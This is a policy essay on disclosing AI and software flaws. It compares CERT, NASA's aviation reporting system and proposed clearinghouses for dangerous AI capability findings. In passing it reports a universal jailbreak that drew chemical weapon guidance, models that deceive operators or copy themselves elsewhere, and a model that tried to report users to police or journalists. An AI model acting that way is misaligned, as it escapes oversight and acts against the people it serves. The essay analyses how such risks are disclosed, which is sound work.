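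The attacks that followed were serious but limited. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that took full control of 25 servers with the help of AI. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still reported no sign of the mass attacks many had expected. Whittaker's verdict therefore seems more accurate. The embargo served its main purpose, which was to give the largest hosts time to prepare. It could do much less for everyone else. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

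### Who pays for the centre and the catalogue

The centre has depended on the US government from the start. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, described it as funded by the Defense Department, which still sponsors the Software Engineering Institute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber agency, sponsors the centre's work on vulnerabilities. The centre is therefore far more independent of vendors than of the US government. A foreign company reporting a sensitive flaw has to trust a body whose sponsors may see the report early, and the Tor case gives it a reason to hesitate.

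The CVE catalogue also depends on a single government sponsor. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it under a contract with CISA. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. Losing the catalogue would have left vendors, researchers and security software without a common way to refer to new flaws. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. Several board members announced a non-profit foundation to take over the catalogue, because they thought a resource used worldwide should not rely on one government.

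The catalogue continued after its contract extension ran out in March 2026, and the two PHP flaws received their numbers that autumn. The centre still accepts reports, now including some about AI. But the catalogue, which the whole industry relied on, had come within a day of losing its contract because one agency had not renewed it. An intermediary for AI findings with a single government funder could face the same threat, perhaps just after reporting something the government disliked.

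A coordinator's funding also determines how many reports it can handle. Since July, the PHP security team has worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and it attributes the growing volume to AI-assisted research. The US government has responded to the large number of flaws that AI finds with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle.

### Extending the method to jailbreaks

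Jailbreaks resemble software flaws more than other AI safety problems do. The developer can usually block a jailbreak after hearing of it, and a public description may help attackers until then. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic set up a disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unusually open. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

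By that description, Anthropic still has a large say in the date, whereas the CERT Coordination Center can publish over a vendor's objections. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks through bounty programmes, but participants must first be accepted and sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The CERT Coordination Center's guidance advises researchers to consider the legal implications of any such agreement before they report a flaw.

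Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that three other companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, arguing that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

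They have a stake, as researchers who want better treatment from these companies. Google also has a point, since a developer that blocks one wording may leave similar ones open. But this argument concerns how long an embargo should last, and it does not explain why a researcher with evidence of a serious jailbreak should have to report it through a thumbs-down button.

Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some AI developers do not reply to reports. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that could later help someone sue it for negligence. Software vendors have similar fears, but the CERT Coordination Center will publish even if they do not reply, so ignoring a report gains them little.

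In July 2026, researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems into the centre's coordination process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a separate clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each report, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Participating developers would fund its bounties and help write its grading standard. Its core staff would need another source of funding so that developers don't pay the wages of the people grading reports about their systems.

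### When there is nothing to patch

A disclosure deadline suits a jailbreak much better than it suits the dangerous capability that the jailbreak exposes. A developer can block one jailbreak technique, but the capability remains in the model, and another technique may expose it next month.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it | The vendor, once users install the patch | The developer, if it runs the model on its own servers | Often nobody |
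| What publication without a fix does | Exposes the vendor's customers | Gives attackers a working technique | Tells attackers which model to use |
| When secrecy can end | When most users have had time to update | When the affected developers have blocked the technique | No obvious date |

The threat of publication motivates a software vendor because the vendor can avoid the consequences by fixing the flaw in time. An AI developer that cannot remove a dangerous capability does not have that option, so publishing at the deadline would harm the developer without making anyone safer. Most of the harm would fall on others who had no part in the delay, such as hospitals that would have to treat the victims of an attack.

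A threat to publish a dangerous AI finding would not be credible. The CERT Coordination Center will publish an unpatched flaw in a router because the damage is usually limited and customers can at least disconnect the device. No responsible body would publish a working route to a pathogen just because a company had missed a 45-day deadline. The developer would know this and could wait without fear of publication.

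Among software cases, Meltdown and Spectre come closest to a dangerous capability in a model that will not change. Updates made the flaws harder to exploit, with some loss of speed, but could not remove the underlying design from processors already in use. Publication was still worthwhile because defenders could act on it. Likewise, if companies that make DNA to order can tighten their screening in response to a capability finding, a coordinator has a reason to tell them quickly.

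A deadline for capability findings would therefore have to apply to something the developer can do. For example, the developer might have 14 days to warn the relevant defenders or add safeguards, after which the intermediary would warn the defenders itself. The public could later learn that the model had crossed a threshold and whether the developer had acted in time, without learning how to reproduce the result. This would keep some of the pressure on the developer, but the intermediary would need to identify the defenders and earn their trust before the finding arrived. The PHP team lacked contacts at some of the largest hosting companies and had ten weeks to find them.

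## NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation

In aviation, the person who knows most about a hazard is often the pilot who made the mistake, whereas people who report software flaws to the CERT Coordination Center have usually found a mistake in someone else's product. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such hazards to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead of to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their certificates.

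### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in bad weather. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and discovered it only after landing. They told their company's new reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for confidential reporting, notes that there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalls that United did tell the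 FAA, which replied that it did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. Under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would discipline nobody involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which promised anonymity only on written request and "to the fullest extent permitted by law".

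Pilots largely ignored the programme. Connell says it received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in the legal history *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received a few. Pilots had good reason to be wary, because the FAA had run a scheme for reporting near-collisions from 1968 to 1971 and had withdrawn its immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the scheme. Many participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data.

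The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. NASA was a research agency with no power to punish pilots, and its scientists in California were already studying human error in flight. Aviation organisations agreed to recommend NASA's system to their members once its designers had removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. The system opened on April 15, 1976.

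The FAA and NASA programmes offered similar immunity, so the difference in response is good evidence that it matters who receives the reports. But NASA's programme also had union support and stronger protection for airlines, which may explain part of the difference.

### From report to alert

A pilot who misunderstands a clearance, descends too early and lands safely can report the error to NASA directly or through an airline that forwards its safety reports. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They first look for crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA receives both kinds, with the reporter's name still attached.

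If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that can act, such as the FAA or an airport. NASA cannot order anyone to fix the problem.

The reporter's name and contact details are on a section of the form called the identity strip. An analyst may use them to phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the account that could identify the reporter or other people. In the public database, which contains about 7% of reports, the airport may appear only as "ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

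The pilot now holds the only proof of who sent the report, so NASA could not comply with a court order to name the pilot. The Software Engineering Institute had no such protection in the Tor case. The protection is incomplete, however, because NASA still holds the names on reports it has not finished processing.

### The limits of immunity

Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller. It may then record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets all four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

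- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or an action by the FAA that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

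The original waiver was broader, since one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to abolish it while keeping reports anonymous. He said that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

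Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the system, replied that over a quarter of the lost cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. After a hearing, Bond agreed to negotiate with the system's advisory committee, which represented pilots, controllers and other users. As Eisenbraun describes, the resulting compromise limited the waiver to people who filed a report themselves and had no recent violation. The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations.

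NASA ran the reporting system, but the FAA controlled the incentive that made people use it. Congress and the system's users protected that incentive, which NASA could not have done alone.

### The reporter's choice

A pilot deciding whether to report can compare what the report might achieve with what it might cost. The pilot should report when

**B > pP + qE**

Here B is the value the pilot places on the expected safety benefit. P is the harm to the pilot from punishment, and p is the chance that the report leads to it. E is the harm from exposure, such as trouble with an employer, and q is the chance of exposure.

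The following numbers are invented. B is 10, P is 200 and E is 100. If the pilot sends a signed report to the regulator, p is 20% and q is 15%. Anonymity lowers both to 2%, and immunity reduces P to zero.

| Protection | Expected punishment | Expected exposure | Total cost | Does the pilot report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 55 | No |
| Immunity only | 0 | 15 | 15 | No |
| Anonymity only | 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
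| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Anonymity alone is enough in this example, which was essentially Bond's argument in 1979. But pilots act on what they believe the chances are. If a pilot distrusts the promise of anonymity and puts both chances at 8%, the expected loss is 24 without immunity and 8 with it, so the pilot reports only with immunity. Immunity therefore protects pilots if anonymity fails.

The actual waiver also rewards reporting, because it covers violations that the FAA discovers by itself. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake can reduce the expected punishment by reporting it, which explains the airline's blank forms. People also report for reasons other than self-protection. Connell says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions.

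### What the reports have changed

The system had received over 2.3 million reports by its fiftieth anniversary and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The system was receiving just over 5,000 reports a year when the waiver was narrowed in 1979, so the change clearly did not destroy it.

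Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing based on 2025 intake, projects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines. For these forwarded reports, NASA is an intermediary between the pilot and the FAA, but the employer already has the information. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year.

Good evidence shows that alerts lead to specific repairs. In the system's first three months, Billings recorded 130 alerts and 108 responses, and in 70 of those the respondents said action was under way. In one later case, controllers at Las Vegas told a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, although the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had already reported the same problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. This was the kind of warning that had failed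 to reach TWA in 1974. Pilots also reported blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

The system's effect on accidents is much less certain. NASA says reports contributed substantially to the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight, but it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one hazard may only mean that more pilots are reporting it.

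Bond claimed in 1979 that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from the system. The FAA was trying to weaken the immunity at the time, which gave it a motive to say this, and the Las Vegas case is a counterexample. But the system's own advisory committee conceded that year that the system had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations that run aviation.

### Separation inside one government

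ASRS is independent of the FAA's enforcement staff, but not of the US government or the FAA's budget, because NASA is a federal agency and the FAA pays for much of the system. According to Connell, ASRS's funding had been flat since 1997 even as the number of reports kept increasing.

This limited separation has been enough for pilots, because they mainly fear losing the right to fly and NASA has no say in that. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but pilots would probably have stopped reporting their own mistakes if enforcement staff had been using the reports.

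NASA's handling of a different aviation project was less reassuring. It had surveyed about 24,000 pilots about safety, and in 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press. According to the House Science Committee's *Committee Members Urge NASA to Speed Release of Air Safety Survey Data*, NASA argued that publication could affect public confidence in airlines and their "commercial welfare". NASA's head told Congress in the *Statement of Michael D. Griffin* (2007) that he had learned of the refusal only the week before and had ordered an investigation.

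Griffin rejected the commercial argument and promised to release whatever the law allowed. He said some delay was necessary because the data identified airlines, airports and pilots who had been promised anonymity, Seed Daily reported. The survey was separate from ASRS, and NASA changed course under pressure from Congress. Still, the episode shows that an agency with no regulatory role can put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. An intermediary without enforcement powers faces one less source of pressure, but industry could still capture it.

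As a federal agency, NASA is also subject to freedom of information requests. It relies on general exemptions to protect reporters' identities, whereas Congress has given some comparable health care reports a specific legal privilege.

An AI intermediary would need to be separate from more of the government than ASRS is, because a dangerous capability finding may interest the military and intelligence agencies as well as a regulator. CAISI's tests might have been more credible if it had belonged to a different department from the one that suspended Fable 5, but both departments would still have answered to the president.

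### Removing a name when there are few suspects

ASRS can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If an intermediary warned that an unnamed model due for release in three weeks had helped novices with dangerous biological work, anyone who followed the industry could probably guess the developer. A vaguer warning would hide the source better, but defenders would learn less from it. Although an airport can repaint a confusing taxiway without knowing which airline complained, an agency that wants to restrict access to a dangerous model has to know which model it is.

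Immunity would not solve this problem either, because a developer can lose its trade secrets and reputation through exposure alone. The protection is also incomplete, since the FAA waived discipline in its 1975 programme but kept the power to take corrective action. For an AI developer, this might mean withdrawing its most profitable model, which could cost far more than any fine.

The aviation model suits individuals better. Thousands of employees, contractors and outside researchers may see a filter fail or a manager skip a test. An intermediary could combine their reports and warn every developer about a common weakness without naming anyone. But if only five of a company's staff had witnessed an event, the company might work out who reported it.

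Developers could also forward their internal safety reports automatically, as airlines do. This would guard against repeating United's mistake of warning only its own staff. NASA cautions that an organisation running its own reporting system may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. The same could happen when AI companies share reports only with each other. Automatically copying reports to an outside body would reduce that temptation only if the company could not choose which reports to send.

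Even if sources were willing to report, an AI intermediary could not copy NASA's practice of destroying the original report. ASRS looks for patterns across many reports and does not need to prove that each one is true. A single report of a dangerous capability could delay a release or trigger a costly response, so somebody would have to check it first. The intermediary would need to keep the evidence and a way to contact the sender until the check was complete.

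## The proposal for a clearinghouse for AI capability reports

In June 2024 Joe O'Brien and five colleagues published *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a plan for checking reports of dangerous AI capabilities and passing them to people who could respond. The plan draws on interviews with 66 experts from governments, AI companies, evaluators, think tanks and universities. It centres on a clearinghouse, a US government office that would collect reports from many sources and distribute them. A government office would not be a neutral intermediary, but any intermediary would have to do much of the same work.

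### The gaps in 2024

Defenders have the best chance to prepare while attackers do not know of a capability or cannot access it. O'Brien and colleagues name four gaps that could keep defenders from using this time well.

Tests do not reliably reveal what models can do, a problem called the evaluation gap. A test built for one company's model may not work on another's, and many of the experts independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The plan does not try to solve this problem, though it asks Congress to pay for more government testing.

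People who find dangerous AI capabilities have reasons not to report them. Reporting carries commercial risks, and the testing itself may break the law. A researcher who prompts a model until it works out nuclear secrets could face charges under the Atomic Energy Act, and someone who makes an illegal drug to check a model's design commits a crime. Outside evaluators and developers also had no clear way to settle disagreements about how severe a finding was.

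The other two gaps were inside the government. The coordination gap was that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, received some test results but had neither the mandate nor the staff to distribute them widely. The defence gap was that no agency was clearly responsible for responding to some dangers, such as a model that deceives its operators or copies itself to other computers.

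### From report to response

Under the plan, Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version written for Congress, applies this duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that officials could later change. The full plan also calls for deadlines, and cites a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident.

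Anyone else could report voluntarily through an online form. Employees of AI companies would have a separate route to officials who understand AI. A company could also sign an agreement that limits what agencies may do with the information it shares.

A report would identify the model and describe the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques. This would protect trade secrets and keep part of the method out of government files. But if extra training had brought out the capability, the coordinator could not repeat the result from the report alone.

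The coordinator would sort reports by type and send each one to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. For example, the health department would lead on biology, and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, would lead on cyberattacks. The coordinator would lead on dangers that no agency covers.

O'Brien and colleagues would judge urgency by adapting a system that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed for software flaws. It sorts flaws by the response they need, from "Track" to "Act". They prefer this to a severity score from 1 to 10, which often does little to help officials decide what to do. Officials would still need to agree on what the labels mean, because one official might call a danger "high" if it could kill 10 people and another only if it could kill 1,000. The president and the National Security Council would take over if a threat could kill hundreds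 of people or more.

### A cyber capability discovered during training

The plan includes an imagined case in which everything works:

1. Partway through training, a leading developer finds that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA.
3. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer improves its security and restricts how people can use the model.
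4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several industries so that operators can repair them. The government also requires AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
5. Over the next year, far fewer cyberattacks on infrastructure succeed.
6. A hostile state then builds a similar model and attacks, with very little effect.

Part of this imagined case happened with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, although Anthropic ran the defensive programme itself. But in the imagined case, the developer reports promptly, CISA confirms the result, and nobody disputes who may use the model or whether the government can stop its release. The main disputes over Mythos and Fable 5 were about those two questions, and the plan has no procedure for settling them.

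The ending also depends on defenders having a year, but *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that Chinese AI is only seven to eight months behind the best American models. Repairs may also fail to reach many users, as with the PHP flaws.

### A tool that designs viruses

In the plan's biological case, university researchers test a new version of an AI tool that can design viruses. More of its designs look workable with each version. Some do not resemble known pathogens, so companies that make DNA to order might not recognise them as dangerous.

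The researchers report the finding to the developer, which may be legally required to inform the coordinator. If no law requires this and the developer does not report the finding, the researchers can report it to the coordinator themselves. The coordinator alerts a group led by the health or defence department, which checks the finding in a military laboratory. Officials may then ask the developer to limit access to people who work for a recognised institution and have a good reason to use the tool. They also work with DNA companies to improve screening, and may use the tool to develop vaccines.

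In this case, many more people could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, and someone might release one openly. Cyber defenders can use a dangerous model to find the flaws it would exploit, but biological defenders have to build separate protections, such as new screening methods, before the capability spreads.

A biological finding is also harder to check. An independent expert with access to a model can test a cyber capability on a computer, as Katie Moussouris could have done with Fable 5. Testing whether a designed virus works may require a secure laboratory and legal permission that few private bodies have. This is a good practical reason to involve the government, but not necessarily to send it the report first.

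### Choosing an office

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious agency to host the coordinator. BIS already received reports and knew the AI industry. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had technical expertise and was not part of a regulator, which might reassure companies. CISA had experience sharing threat information with businesses, and the Energy Department had classified laboratories. The shorter version for Congress proposed BIS.

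They preferred a government office because the reports would affect national security and need strong protection. Kraprayoon and colleagues add that public safety is a government responsibility, and that much of the expertise on biological weapons and cyber defence is hard to find outside government.

Both versions give outside bodies a smaller role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or an organisation such as the Software Engineering Institute, MITRE or the Frontier Model Forum, could lead work on a common format for reports and a shared scale of urgency. Whoever writes the scale influences which findings reach the president.

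The proposal includes a non-governmental coordinator only as a fallback, in case the government does not create its own. It might not need a new law and could probably hire more easily than a government one. The full plan cites the CERT Coordination Center as a precedent, and the shorter one suggests MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute as hosts. Both organizations depend heavily on US government money, so even the fallback would be independent of AI companies but not of the government.

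### The end of mandatory reporting

BIS received the reports under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the Act was a secure basis for permanent reporting, because officials had previously used this power only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement.

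President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as he told Congress in a letter in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Defense Production Act's authorisation lapsed that September, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 brought back a voluntary form of government review. According to the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. That would be too late for the imagined cyber case, in which the developer reports during training. The institute wants disclosure to cover every sufficiently capable system at any stage of development. Earlier disclosure matters because companies run their most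 capable models internally for weeks before public release, as IAPS's *Scaling Securely* notes.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

O'Brien and colleagues mainly want information to flow from AI companies to the government. In July 2026 Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a centre where classified information would also flow back to the companies. A company may know that its model can help with a biological weapon, but not whether any hostile group is trying to build one or which step is holding the group back. Intelligence agencies may know those things but not what the model can do.

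Companies would give the centre their capability findings, dangerous prompts and outputs, and signs of suspicious use. They would not hand over trade secrets or records that identify users. Government experts would combine this material with intelligence, test models on classified questions and warn companies about threats.

Secrecy would make the exchange difficult. Security clearances take a long time to obtain, and Hersman expects only a small group of US citizens to hold them. A developer's best biosecurity expert might be unable to read the full warning because they are not a US citizen. Company staff without clearances could receive versions with the most sensitive details removed.

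Hersman would start with biological risk, partly because of broad agreement that it is coming. Companies and agencies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but have no comparable system for biological threats, where the intelligence is also more sensitive.

Companies and government would govern the centre together, and a firewall would prevent officials from using shared information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Both features are meant to win companies' trust. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence itself.

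It is unclear whether blocking a model's release would count as "punitive". A developer might tell the centre that its new model could help novices make a pathogen, but plan to release it anyway. If the firewall stops officials from using the report to block the release, the warning loses much of its value, but if officials can use it, the developer has a reason not to report. Officials would probably call the intervention protective and the company would call it punishment, much as they disagreed over the withdrawal of Fable 5.

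A firewall also covers only what passes through the centre. Andy Jassy told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak by phone, so the firewall would not have stopped them from acting on it. The FAA's waiver addresses a similar gap for pilots. Hersman suggests legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, but does not say whether it would apply if the government learned of a threat elsewhere.

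### Other ways to arrange reporting

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report to several recipients rather than a single office. Developers would send commercially sensitive details only to government, but would also share information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive their competitors' reports only if they contributed their own. Developers could also pay a deposit and recover it gradually as they kept their promises. Reports to competitors could omit the developer's name, though Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess it from the tests.

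If outside experts receive the same warning as the government, officials cannot easily bury or exaggerate it. But the experts would need security that many universities lack.

Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. Companies would report voluntarily at first, with a plan to require reporting if they stopped cooperating. Rosen and Covino would give the central role to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under their proposal, CAISI would supply what it learned from companies and outside evaluators, and the intelligence office would add secret information and warn defenders.

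| Proposal | Who receives findings | What companies gain | Who takes part from outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability clearinghouse (2024) | One US government office | Legal protection and news of defensive uses | Companies and civil society, in working groups |
| Responsible reporting (2024) | Several agencies, other developers and independent experts | Competitors' safety information | Experts, who also advise government |
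| CAISI as lead agency (2025) | CAISI | Help with testing and security | Researchers at federally funded centres |
| Intelligence hub (2026) | The national intelligence office, working with CAISI | Threat intelligence | Experts whom the government vets in advance |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (2026) | A joint centre | Classified intelligence and a firewall against punishment | Companies, which share control |

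None of these would be independent of both companies and government. The Fusion Center would give companies the most power, which creates a risk of capture because they would help govern the body that assessed their models. The intelligence hub would have the best view of foreign threats but probably the weakest claim to neutrality, since intelligence agencies may want to use a dangerous capability themselves.

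### Whether a government coordinator can be neutral

O'Brien and colleagues say that their coordinator needs to be impartial and that its funding and staffing should protect it from undue influence, but they do not propose rules on who could appoint or dismiss its head. An office in the Commerce Department would answer to the commerce secretary, and ultimately to the president.

The Fable 5 dispute shows this weakness. BIS, the coordinator that Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred, administers the export controls that the government used against Anthropic. A developer that reported a dangerous capability to BIS would give evidence to the office best placed to restrict its product. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls Washington's volatile politics "anything but reassuring to AI labs".

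Companies had reasons to be cautious even before the dispute. Egan and colleagues mention a report that lawyers had advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because helping could expose the company to liability and regulation. They also describe the criticism Anthropic received after it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models, so Anthropic had looked worse mainly because it was more open.

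Supporters of a government coordinator can reply that a private body would lack secret intelligence, such as any evidence of Chinese access to Mythos. It also could not order a company to secure a model, or direct several federal agencies in an emergency.

This reply is convincing for only some of the work. Nobody needs secret intelligence to confirm who sent a report, sort it by type or keep a dated record of what it said. Many responses do not need a government order either. O'Brien and colleagues' own list includes developers restricting access, cloud companies refusing to host a model and DNA companies improving their screening. The government is essential for comparing a finding with intelligence, testing a dangerous pathogen or forcing a company to act.

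An outside coordinator could receive reports and send them to the responsible agencies and other defenders at the same time. Officials would still decide how to use their powers, but they would no longer be the only people who knew what the finder had reported. The coordinator would sometimes misjudge how urgent a report was because it could not see classified intelligence. Security clearances for its staff would help, but the government could withdraw them after a disagreement, just as a developer can withdraw an evaluator's access to its models.

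A 2026 proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists comes close to this division of work. Federally funded research centres, including those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon, would assess models under Executive Order 14409, and government agencies would make the final decision. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on AI developers for money but makes them more dependent on the government. The proposal acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money.

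Using a US government coordinator also creates a problem abroad. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, supports giving CAISI or BIS a role in receiving sensitive reports, but warns that too much secrecy could make other countries suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues leave international sharing for later research, while Hersman would begin with existing partners such as Britain. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil would still depend on the US government to decide whether to tell it about a biological threat.

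### Overload and false alarms

Under the 2024 plan, the clearinghouse would have 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Most would initially come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. If each company reported on six kinds of danger every quarter, they would send 120 to 240 reports a year. Whistleblowers and the public would send the rest.

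The budget works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report, compared with roughly $24 for aviation reports, which NASA does not have to verify.

The estimate may now be too low. AI tools make it easy to write a plausible report, as the PHP security team has found. O'Brien and colleagues expected public reports to be numerous and often unreliable. They also warned that if the rules were vague, companies might report too much for fear of being punished for leaving something out. They cite the CyberTipline, a US hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material, as a system that has struggled with its reports.

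Even careful triage would produce many false alarms if serious dangers were rare. Suppose the coordinator receives 1,000 reports, and 10 describe a serious danger. Its staff flag 9 of those 10, but also 5% of the other 990. They would send out about 59 warnings, of which only 9, or 15%, would be right. If stricter rules reduced false alarms to 1% of the 990 but caught only 7 of the 10 dangers, about 41% of warnings would be right, but defenders would not hear about three serious dangers.

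Defenders who receive too many false alarms may begin to ignore alarms altogether. A false alarm can also do direct harm if officials act on it, as they may have done with Fable 5. A second check before any drastic step would reduce this risk but delay the response to a real emergency.

Kraprayoon and colleagues would begin with a "fire alarm" that responds to large jumps in capability. This limits the workload, but several experts interviewed for the full plan worried that small improvements could add up to a danger without ever setting off the alarm. Closer monitoring would catch more of these improvements but would generate more reports and require more staff.

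The full plan would also give trusted reporters, such as AI companies and established evaluators, an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue. This would save time, but a company's reassuring account of its model could reach officials before an unknown researcher's evidence that contradicts it. The coordinator could limit this bias by fully checking a random sample of low-priority reports and publishing how often its first judgement was wrong.

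## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

The US government now runs a clearinghouse much like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it collects the flaws that AI models find in software, not findings about the models. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14. Some of the agencies behind it also break into computers and could use the flaws it receives, a problem that any state-run clearinghouse would have.

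### Who runs it and what it accepts

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the Treasury secretary responsible for forming the clearinghouse. The secretary must consult CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director, who advises the president. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

Treasury manages Gold Eagle and CISA helps run it. The White House (2026) credited open-source groups and infrastructure companies with helping build it, but named none of them. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The Commerce Department had lifted its last controls on Mythos two weeks earlier.

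Gold Eagle takes in bulk reports of flaws found by AI. CISA tells people with an ordinary report to keep using VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform, and tells victims of an ongoing attack to use existing incident channels, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

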